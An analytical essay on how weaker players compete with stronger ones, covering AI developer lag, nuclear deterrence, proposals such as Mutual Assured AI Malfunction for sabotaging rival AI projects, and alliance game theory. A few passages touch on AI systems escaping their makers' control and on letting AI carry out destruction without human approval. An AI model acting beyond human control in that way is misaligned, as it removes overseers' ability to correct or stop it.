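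Buying the leader's technology means giving up first place, which makes sense for a company that cares more about using the technology than owning it. The company should compare the deal with its next best option. If the laggard in the table could earn 3 by using the leader's technology and its only alternative were the long shot, it should pay up to 2.6. It should also consider what would happen if the leader later raised the price or refused to renew the deal.

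### When research pays along the way

Research often leads to products that a company can sell before anyone has won the race. The discussion so far has left out this income. In the patent example, a laggard that needs three breakthroughs and can only match the leader should stay in the race if such sales cover more than about 29% of its research costs. If they cover all of them, it has no financial reason to leave, however far behind it is.

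*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies this idea to a race between two states. Each discovery has some value in itself and might also turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides.

When small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research. It may stop on its own, or the leader can persuade it to stop by sharing older discoveries, which give the laggard useful technology without paying for research. The leader may gain from sharing even if the laggard has almost no chance of winning, because the laggard would otherwise cause more accidents.

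When small advances are worth a lot, the laggard has reason to keep doing research even if it is far behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a period of research costs 1, adds 0.25 in expected accident damage, and produces a discovery 40% of the time. If the laggard makes a discovery the leader already has, it gets 0.45 in every later period. With future benefits discounted by 5% per period, this comes to about 8.6. A period of research is therefore worth about 3.4 to the laggard, compared with a total cost of 1.25, even if it has no hope of winning the race.

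The leader then finds it harder to persuade the laggard to stop. A distant laggard would gladly stop in exchange for the leader's technology, but the leader has little to fear from a distant laggard and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A very close laggard would rather keep racing. In this example, both sides would accept a deal only if the laggard were two discoveries behind. The size of that gap depends on the chosen values, and the model has only two players, but the basic reason for staying in the race should hold more widely. A leader that wants a laggard to stop has to replace the income from the laggard's research as well as its hope of winning.

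### How far behind AI developers are

The best public evidence on laggards in AI comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

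Kimi was 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is best to compare models at release. Open-weight developers have stayed in the race without catching up. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. In cybersecurity they were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at roughly four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten on those with private data.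 Developers may be tuning their models to tests they can see, so a laggard should use tests that nobody could train for to learn its true position.

All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a laggard three months behind the leader's best product could be much further behind in research.

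How much a three-month lag matters depends on the prize. In a market where customers keep buying new models, a company can make money while staying three months behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on one general index, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Many customers would probably accept the slightly lower score for half the price.

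Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes a similar division of the market, in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This division resembles Stafford and Trager's case in which small advances are worth a lot, and it helps explain why developers that have never led stay in the race.

But suppose the prize goes to whoever first builds superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. A three-month lag could be decisive if the last steps went quickly, or easy to make up if they took years and needed a new idea. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain, so a player that is behind can't calculate its chances as it could in the patent example. It can still decide in advance how far it is willing to fall behind, and count only the income it would earn even if it lost.

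### Imitating and buying in AI

AI developers can imitate a rival through distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. American companies have accused Chinese ones of relying on it. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but can't put it in the lead. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's design. She Zongming also notes that K3.1 Pro improved again after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

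That is some evidence that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on copying. It doesn't show how much copying helped, since some copying can get past defences and a developer could have collected outputs before the defences were in place. The safer conclusion for a laggard is that it shouldn't rely on help the leader is trying to cut off.

Apple has chosen to buy technology from Google. In June 2026 it announced new models for its Apple Intelligence features, developed with Google using the technology behind Google's Gemini models (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*). The new version of Apple's assistant, Siri, runs on a custom Gemini model, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). The arrangement was still in place in late September, when *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) described five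 models built from Gemini and noted that Apple was not offering the new Siri in the European Union.

Apple still does some of the work of building its models. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys, as MacDailyNews reported in *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple adapts the models it does use and runs them on its own devices and servers, so it has bought the most expensive part of the research while keeping the work closest to its customers.

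This suits Apple because it earns most of its money from devices and doesn't need the world's best model to sell them. A company that sells only its model would find this much harder, since its supplier could sell directly to its customers. Apple is also taking a risk, because Google competes with it in phones. Apple would be in a stronger position if it kept enough of its own researchers to switch to another supplier, or to an open-weight model a few months behind.

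## Deterring a stronger opponent

A weaker player that can't catch up may still get the stronger one to leave it alone. Deterring an opponent means preventing an action by making the opponent expect to lose more from it than it would gain. The weaker player doesn't have to be able to win a fight, or even to do as much damage as it would suffer.

Suppose a large state could take a province from a small one. The province is worth 10 to the large state and the war would cost it 2, so its net gain would be 8. The small state could retaliate with damage worth 40. The attack isn't worthwhile if

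chance of retaliation × damage > gain − cost of the war

At a 20% chance of retaliation, the expected damage is 8, so the large state breaks even. Any higher chance should deter it. If the small state could do damage worth 400, a chance just above 2% would be enough.

Deterrence requires that the opponent have something to lose. A small software company with a few good patents may be able to deter a large rival from suing it, because a countersuit would threaten the rival's much larger sales. The same patents would not deter a company that sells no products and makes its money from lawsuits.

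The weaker player can also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. The two work together, as the table shows for the same province.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Attacker's expected net gain | Chance of retaliation needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 20% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 3 | 7.5% |
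| 20% | 0 | 0% |

Denial is more credible than retaliation, since almost any state will defend its own territory, but a small state might not want to retaliate after it has already lost. But denial usually takes more strength, and a state that can't hold its border for a week may still be able to destroy a city.

### How France planned to deter the Soviet Union

France built its nuclear force on this reasoning, which the French call *dissuasion du faible au fort*, the deterrence of the strong by the weak. The air force general Pierre Marie Gallois, who set it out in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960), argued that France didn't need to match the Soviet arsenal, only to be able to do more damage than conquering France was worth. In 2025 France still had far fewer warheads than Russia, about 290 compared with more than 4,000.

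France would be destroyed if it ever carried out its threat, so an opponent may not believe it. Gallois and President Charles de Gaulle thought relying on the United States was even less credible, because an American president would have to risk New York to save Paris, while a French president would be retaliating for an attack on France itself.

The threat of nuclear retaliation works well against an invasion but less well against a small encroachment. If an attacker wanted only a border village worth 1 to it, and would lose 0.2 in taking it, a 2% chance of suffering damage of 40 would be enough to deter it. But the attacker may not believe there is even a 2% chance that a government would risk its capital over a village, so a state with a small nuclear arsenal still needs soldiers.

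### What a deterrent needs

The weaker player's means of retaliation must survive the opponent's first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the attacker's expected payoff from striking first as

πV − (1 − π)D − I

where π is the chance of destroying the arsenal before anyone can use it, V is the prize, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is the cost of striking. With a prize of 10, damage of 40 and a cost of 2, the attacker breaks even when π is 84%. An arsenal with a better than 16% chance of surviving should therefore be enough. The figure is lower than the earlier 20% because here an attacker that suffers retaliation also loses the prize.

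A small force can meet this standard even if most of it is very vulnerable. If a state has ten missiles and each has a 2% chance of surviving, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. This holds only if the missiles survive or fail independently. If the attacker learns where they all are, or disables the only radio station that relays launch orders, the ten may be no safer than one. France reduced this problem by supplementing its bombers and land-based missiles with missile submarines, which began patrols in 1972.

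The weaker player also needs a reason to retaliate, since retaliating after an attack may only bring more destruction. It can make the decision in advance by giving a commander standing orders or automating part of the response. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that automated decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. They also warn that an AI system short of superintelligence could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and that an adversary could manipulate it.

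Automating retaliation is a poor choice if it also makes accidental launches more likely. A system with a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake has about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years. A state that needs only a 16% or 20% chance of retaliation to deter an attack has little reason to accept that risk to raise the chance to 90%.

Finally, a deterrent works only if the opponent knows about it before acting. The Soviet Union kept its dead hand secret, so the system could hardly have deterred anyone, though it may have made Soviet leaders less hasty in a crisis. A weaker player should usually publicise that it can retaliate and hide the details that would help an attacker prevent retaliation. France, for example, is open about having submarines but keeps their locations secret.

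### Threatening to run a risk

A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is often hard to believe. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war might still put its forces on alert, or send troops to a place where fighting could escalate. Each step in this strategy, called brinkmanship, adds some danger that neither side fully controls, and the opponent has to decide whether to keep going.

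Schelling compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, the other may give in before someone slips.

The winner in such a contest should be the side willing to run the greater risk, if both know how much the other would accept. The most that a side will accept, compared with backing down, is

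value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

A large state that would gain 10 and lose 40 in a disaster would accept a risk of up to 20%. A small state that would lose 70 in a disaster but values keeping what it has at 30 would accept a risk of up to 30%, so it can hold out longer even though it would lose more in a disaster. Resolve, which helped explain why some weaker sides outlasted great powers in long wars, can also matter before any fighting begins.

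In practice, neither side knows exactly how much risk the other will accept, so in Robert Powell's game-theoretic models of brinkmanship from the late 1980s, the more resolute side can be the one that backs down. Those models gave ordinary military strength little role. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds it through a trade-off in which using more force makes an attacker more likely to win the fighting but also raises the danger that the war becomes nuclear.

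Suppose a limited attack has a 50% chance of success and a 5% risk of disaster, while a full invasion has a 90% chance of success and a 25% risk. For an attacker with 10 to gain and 40 to lose, the limited attack is worth

0.95 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 2.75

and the invasion is worth −3.25. Without the nuclear risk, the invasion would have been worth 9 and the limited attack only 5. The small state's weapons therefore keep the war small without preventing it. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Indian forces fought to drive Pakistani troops from the Kargil district of Kashmir but did not cross the line dividing the territory. Fear of escalation was probably one reason, though India also wanted to keep foreign governments on its side.

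If the large state could win 90% of the time with the limited attack, that attack would be worth 6.55, and a 5% risk of disaster would be far too small to deter it. A weaker player should therefore be strong enough on the ground to defeat a quick, limited attack. The attacker then has to choose between using dangerous amounts of force and not attacking.

### Do larger arsenals win crises?

If the French argument is right, having more warheads than the opponent shouldn't matter much once both sides can do terrible damage. Matthew Kroenig disputes this in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), arguing that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept a greater risk of one and its opponent should back down first.

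Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001. Some involved more than two states, so there were 26 pairs of opponents, and Kroenig assessed the outcome for each side separately. The side with more warheads achieved its main goals 54% of the time, compared with 15% for the other side. The difference remained after Kroenig accounted for conventional military strength.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. About 20% of the threats made by nuclear states succeeded, compared with 32% of those made by states without nuclear weapons. After controlling for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective. Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are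 a poor way to seize territory and that using them over a limited demand would do the user more harm than good.

Each side has objected to the other's sample. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 counted twice, and the 26 come from only 20 crises. It is also hard to say who won some of these crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kroenig points out that most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were not between two nuclear states, so they are weak evidence on whether having more warheads helps. Their data also leave out attempts to deter an opponent.

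The percentages correspond to about 14 successes for the better-armed side and four for the other. If both sides had been equally likely to succeed and the 18 cases were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But the cases aren't independent, because the United States was the better-armed side in many of them. It also had other advantages that could explain its successes. Kroenig's result is therefore some evidence that being better armed helps, but not strong evidence.

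A weaker player can accept both findings without giving up on deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result concerns forcing an opponent to act, and they allow that nuclear weapons may still deter attacks. Many of the crises Kroenig studied were over limited aims, and none of the crises ended in a nuclear attack on the side with fewer warheads. The safest reading is that a small arsenal protects well against conquest but may not help much in winning concessions, and that a weaker state should be careful about starting a crisis over something its rival also values highly.

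### The danger of building a deterrent

A deterrent protects its owner only once it works. Until then, it gives the stronger player a reason to attack soon.

Suppose a stronger player would lose 8 units of value in opportunities to coerce its neighbour if the neighbour finished building a deterrent, and 3 units if it attacked the unfinished weapons programme. The attack is worthwhile if it has a better than 37.5% chance of stopping the programme permanently. Even a stronger player that never meant to invade might attack to preserve its ability to coerce. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, and Iraq then started a larger secret programme. A weaker state can therefore sometimes recover from an attack, but it may not get the opportunity.

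The weaker player can reduce the danger by finishing quickly or hiding the work. If hidden work is discovered, however, the secrecy may look like proof of aggressive plans. It is safer to rely on some other threat in the meantime. For decades before it had nuclear weapons, North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, so anyone attacking it would have risked heavy losses. A state with no such protection should ask whether better conventional defences, which frighten its neighbours less, would be enough.

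In a race to build superintelligence, the laggard may be the one tempted to attack first, because the leader's project could one day make the laggard's existing deterrent useless. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They write that even if those fears are wrong, states could become quick to attack in a crisis.

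### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed turning that temptation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through superintelligence would threaten to disable the project, first through covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physical attack. If every major power expected this, none would make the attempt.

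According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and so would use force to stop it. They recommend making these threats of force explicit and orderly. Someone could accept the forecast and still think encouraging such threats is a mistake.

MAIM's logic is closer to denial than to punishment, though its name recalls mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a rival would disable the project before it succeeded. The victim also doesn't need to know who disabled it. This answers part of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, in which Wildeford and Delaney doubt that retaliating and tracing attacks would be as reliable as in nuclear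 deterrence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why someone might want a system of deterrence. In its model of the AI race, there is no second strike, and a player cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting. The size of the possible catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision to go ahead. A believable threat of sabotage would give the leader a separate reason to wait.

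#### Would it deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state which halts its project loses roughly what it would lose through sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. This objection is serious because the prize is so large. If the leader would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 5 from a failed project, it would still expect to gain 5.5 by continuing with a 90% chance of being stopped. To deter it, the threat would have to be more than 95% reliable, or the leader would have to lose much more than the project if caught.

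Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that presses on. If rivals threaten the most dangerous methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting the project would take money and time away from research. And a state that ignored several warnings would have revealed its intentions. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs. These points make a good case that threats could slow a race and change its direction, which is much less than preventing one.

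#### Can rivals see what is happening?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues also argue that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often inaccurate. A laggard might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

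Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but say it comes from building superintelligence at all. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still be guessing about each other, with fewer ways to check. They propose inspections and other forms of verification, which they think states will accept only under pressure. This is reasonable, but the threats would probably come before the verification, so the system would be most dangerous when it was new.

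#### What would trigger an attack?

A threat works best if the other side knows what to avoid. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. The policy researcher David Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier line.

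They also argue that a line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a blackout is easy to notice, and the country that caused it knows what it did, whereas AI research becomes autonomous gradually. AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI systems, as Rendall and colleagues note. A government could therefore cross a line against autonomous AI research without intending to, or sincerely deny having crossed it.

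#### Would it lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warn that a state acting on poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance, and expect opinion to change as governments understand what is at stake. A weaker state that relies on this argument still risks retaliation, because the state whose data centre it damages will judge for itself whether the attack was self-defence, and may have a much larger army.

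RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a further reason for caution. In its simplest model of the United States and China, both would grow richest by cooperating, but, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Both sides therefore carry out their threats of sabotage constantly, which means deterrence has failed.

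#### What if the computing power is spread out or protected?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI currently depends on expensive equipment in large buildings that are hard to hide, and that protecting it would put a project at a disadvantage. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on March 1, during a war with the United States. This partly supports their argument, since a much weaker state could evidently reach some of its opponent's computing infrastructure. But these were commercial sites near Iran, and damaging them is very different from stopping a national AI project.

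A leader that expects sabotage will also adapt, by dispersing its computers or guarding them better. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence over racing, but warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Covert options are likely to disappear first, so a laggard can't assume that a threat it can make this year will still be available when it needs it.

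### Making both sides vulnerable on purpose

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a treaty meant to solve several of these problems. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause progress in AI software, share their research and keep building data centres. To enforce the deal, each side places nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. The group calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

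This would deal with the problem of dispersed computing, because each side would agree to stay vulnerable. But it would also make a violation more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A runaway improvement that would have taken a year could then take two weeks, and by 2040 about a day. A victim that took several days to notice a violation and respond might be too late.

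Forethought worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and race, which Chinese companies and citizens would much prefer. Forethought also calculates that mutual destruction would leave China with about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from about half, because each country would keep a reserve in proportion to what it owned before the deal. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would leave the weaker player even further behind. As one remedy, Forethought considers letting AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but this would bring back the problems of the dead hand.

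Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach this point. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, make threats and shout over a new training method until they agree to ban it. A government might refuse to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms, particularly since the rival could use its power over the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critique also notes that experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

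One of the scenario's writers replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better deal. The writer added that the side that is falling behind will generally have more reason to want one. That may be true, but the weaker side also has to get through the period before the deal takes effect. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists essential inspection systems that don't yet exist, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years.

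### Riding out the transition

A state can also prepare to survive a rival's success instead of threatening to prevent it. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side learned to protect its forces well enough to absorb a first strike. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win or slow the race to AGI.

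*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Frelinger and Mueller were advising the leader, but their approach may be more useful to a laggard. It doesn't require the laggard to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence, or to attack a stronger state on uncertain evidence. It also gives the leader less reason to strike first, as long as the laggard's preparations are clearly defensive. For a state that already has nuclear weapons, the main task would be to ensure they can still survive any attack the leader's AI makes possible.

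The main dispute is over whether a superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist and a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard can lose the race and still be safe from conquest, so it has much less reason to sabotage its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. In that case, a laggard that relied on its arsenal to protect it through the transition would discover its mistake too late to correct it.

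No one can test this in advance, but preparing costs fairly little. Submarines that are harder to find and communications that are harder to cut would also be useful against an ordinary opponent. A laggard without nuclear weapons has less to build on and would probably need an ally's protection. No arsenal, however well protected, can deter an AI system that has escaped its makers' control, because the threat of loss may not affect what it does and there may be no government able to call it back.

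## Using allies, the leader's rivals and things the leader needs

A third player can unintentionally improve a weaker player's position. Game theorists illustrate this with the truel, a duel between three people. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* describes one in which Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three and Charles never misses. They take turns in that order until only one is alive, and any of them may miss on purpose.

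While all three are alive, Bob and Charles should shoot at each other, because each would rather face Alice at the end. Alice should therefore fire into the air and let Bob shoot at Charles.

- Two times in three, Bob hits. Alice then has the first shot in a duel with Bob. She hits one time in three, and two times in nine they both miss and start again, so her chance of winning this duel is (1/3) ÷ (1 − 2/9) = 3/7.
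- One time in three, Bob misses and Charles kills him. Alice then has one shot at Charles, with a one in three chance of hitting.

Her overall chance of surviving is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or 39.7%. The table compares this with her other options.

| Alice's first shot | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| At Charles | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
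| At Bob | 26.5% | 25.4% | 48.1% |

The least accurate shooter in a three-way duel becomes the most likely survivor by missing on purpose. If she hit Charles, Bob would have the first shot at her.

Staying out of the fight is a mistake for the weakest player if the middle player is too weak to deal with the strongest. If Alice hit one time in five and Bob only one time in four, she would survive 29.5% of the time by shooting at Charles and 27.5% by firing into the air.

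Alice's strategy also fails if Bob and Charles can agree to kill her first. She then survives only if she hits Charles with her first shot and wins the duel with Bob, a chance of 1/21, or less than 5%. But each man has a better chance of surviving if he breaks the agreement. When Bob's turn comes, he has a 22% chance of surviving if he shoots at Alice as agreed, and a 38% chance if he shoots at Charles instead. Charles would raise his chance from one third to two thirds by killing Bob instead of Alice.

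In their 1997 article "The Truel," quoted in *Truel in the Sun* (2020), Kilgour and Brams list "the fragility of pacts" and the weakness of the best marksman among their most robust findings. However, *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) shows that the outcome can be very different if the players can enforce an agreement. When three players with perfect aim act at the same time, holding fire is never an equilibrium, but an enforceable agreement to hold fire can be stable. A small company that benefits from the rivalry between two large ones therefore has more to fear from a merger between them than from a friendly meeting between their chief executives.

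### Joining the strongest side or opposing it

A weaker player that can't stay neutral has to choose a side. It can join others against the strongest player, which political scientists call balancing, or join the strongest player, which they call bandwagoning.

Suppose three sides with strengths of 45, 30 and 25 compete for one prize. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength (μ = 2), so luck matters less than in a lottery contest. Allies combine their strengths and lose nothing in the fighting. If they win, they either divide the prize in proportion to their strengths or fight each other for it. The table gives the weakest side's average share of the prize.

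| Weakest side's choice | If allies divide the prize | If allies then fight over it |
|---|---|---|
| Fight alone against both | 18% | 18% |
| Join the middle side | 27% | 25% |
| Join the strongest side | 30% | 20% |

The strongest side is the better partner for the weakest side if it will keep its promises, because their alliance is more likely to win. If it won't, the weakest side does better with a partner it has a reasonable chance of beating later. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that it is generally "preferable to bandwagon with friends but to balance with enemies".

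In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) model three members of an authoritarian government and find that two of them may combine against the third even though both foresee that they will fight each other afterwards. The weakest side has reason to join because either alliance is better for it than fighting alone, as the table shows.

In a lottery contest, every figure in the table would be 25%, so the weakest side would gain nothing from an alliance. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, cite a proof by Esteban and Sákovics that no alliance forms in a three-person contest for an indivisible prize if the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. Konishi and Pan find that alliances can form if the efforts are moderately complementary. A weaker player should therefore look for a partner that has what it lacks. A company with good engineers and no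 customers gains more from a partner with a sales force than from one with more engineers.

Real states seem to balance against a threatening power more often than they side with it. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt found that states in the Middle East usually joined forces against the most threatening power, although weak states with no useful ally nearby were more likely to give in to it. The strongest side can also offer protection or technology that nobody else has. The main risk of accepting is that the strongest side will have less reason to keep its ally happy once its rivals have gone.

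### When a gift to an ally helps the giver

Allies can help each other even if neither cares what happens to the other. In *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, Kovenock and Roberson (2008) study two players who face the same opponent on separate sets of fields. They find that one player can sometimes gain by giving resources to the other, because the gift draws the opponent's resources away from the giver.

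Suppose a large company with 100 staff competes against a company with 50 in one region and a company with 5 in another. The regions are equally valuable, and each company wins the share that the General Lotto formula gives it. The large company does best by sending about 76 staff to the first region and 24 to the second. If the company with 50 staff lends 3 to the smaller one, the second region becomes harder to win, and the large company moves about 5 people there.

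| | Staff in first region | Share won by first company | Staff in second region | Share won by second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | 50 against 76 | 32.9% | 5 against 24 | 10.4% |
| After the loan | 47 against 71 | 33.2% | 8 against 29 | 13.7% |

Both companies gain, but the lender gains very little. When the stakes are equal and the opponent outnumbers both allies, a gift can help the giver only if the giver has more than about 5.8 times the receiver's resources and the opponent sees the gift before dividing its forces. A weak player asking for help can therefore point out that helping would also benefit the giver, but it should expect to attract more of the opponent's attention.

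Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, prove that in some situations both allies still gain when part of the gift is lost on the way, however large that part is. In the staff example, both companies gain only if at least 73% of what the first sends is useful to the second. Exchanging fields as well as resources can help both allies in almost every case, as Shah (2023) shows in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*.

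According to Paarporn and Marden, throwing resources away never helps in this model. Surrendering part of the prize to the opponent sometimes does, because what remains is less worth attacking. Publicly committing resources to a customer and then losing that customer can help for much the same reason.

Kovenock and Roberson suggest that their model could explain American aid to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, estimated at $9 billion to $11 billion over four years. The aid is only partial evidence for the model, because the United States also wanted the Soviet Union to defeat Germany, whereas the players in the model are indifferent to each other's success.

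### Why coalitions fall apart

Even when allies share a goal, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose ten small companies would each save $3 million if one of them won a $10 million lawsuit against a dominant supplier. Together they would gain a net $20 million, but a company that paid for the lawsuit alone would lose $7 million, so each may wait for another to pay. Economists call this free-riding. The companies could solve the problem with a contract under which each pays $1 million, provided that no company can refuse to sign and still benefit.

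Rivalry between allies might reduce free-riding. In the model from *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who distrust each other commit more resources to the conflict, which makes them more likely to win, but the weaker allies bear a disproportionate share of the burden. But in one set of laboratory contests, allies together made only half as much effort as their enemy, and they contributed even less when they expected to fight each other over the winnings.

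The stronger player can also buy off a member of the alliance. In the example with sides of strength 45, 30 and 25, suppose that the larger force now always wins a prize of 100, so any two sides can beat the third. If the two weaker sides agree to take 50 each, the strongest can offer the weakest 60 to change sides and keep 40 for itself. The middle side would then get nothing, so it should offer the strongest 50. However the prize is divided, the side left out can make one of the winners a better offer.

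This gives the weakest side as much bargaining power as the strongest, as long as nobody has made a binding agreement. It also means a coalition needs something to hold it together, such as a shared factory or a penalty for leaving. If the coalition would fail without a member that the stronger player could easily tempt away, that member should get more than an equal share.

### Supplies that the stronger player can't quickly replace

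A weaker player may have leverage if the stronger one depends on it for something. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how this works between states. Global trade, finance and communications often pass through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of them can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved.

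Farrell and Newman mainly explained the power of the United States and its allies, but a small state can control a chokepoint too. Its leverage depends on how much the other side would lose each year without the supply and how long it would take to find a substitute.

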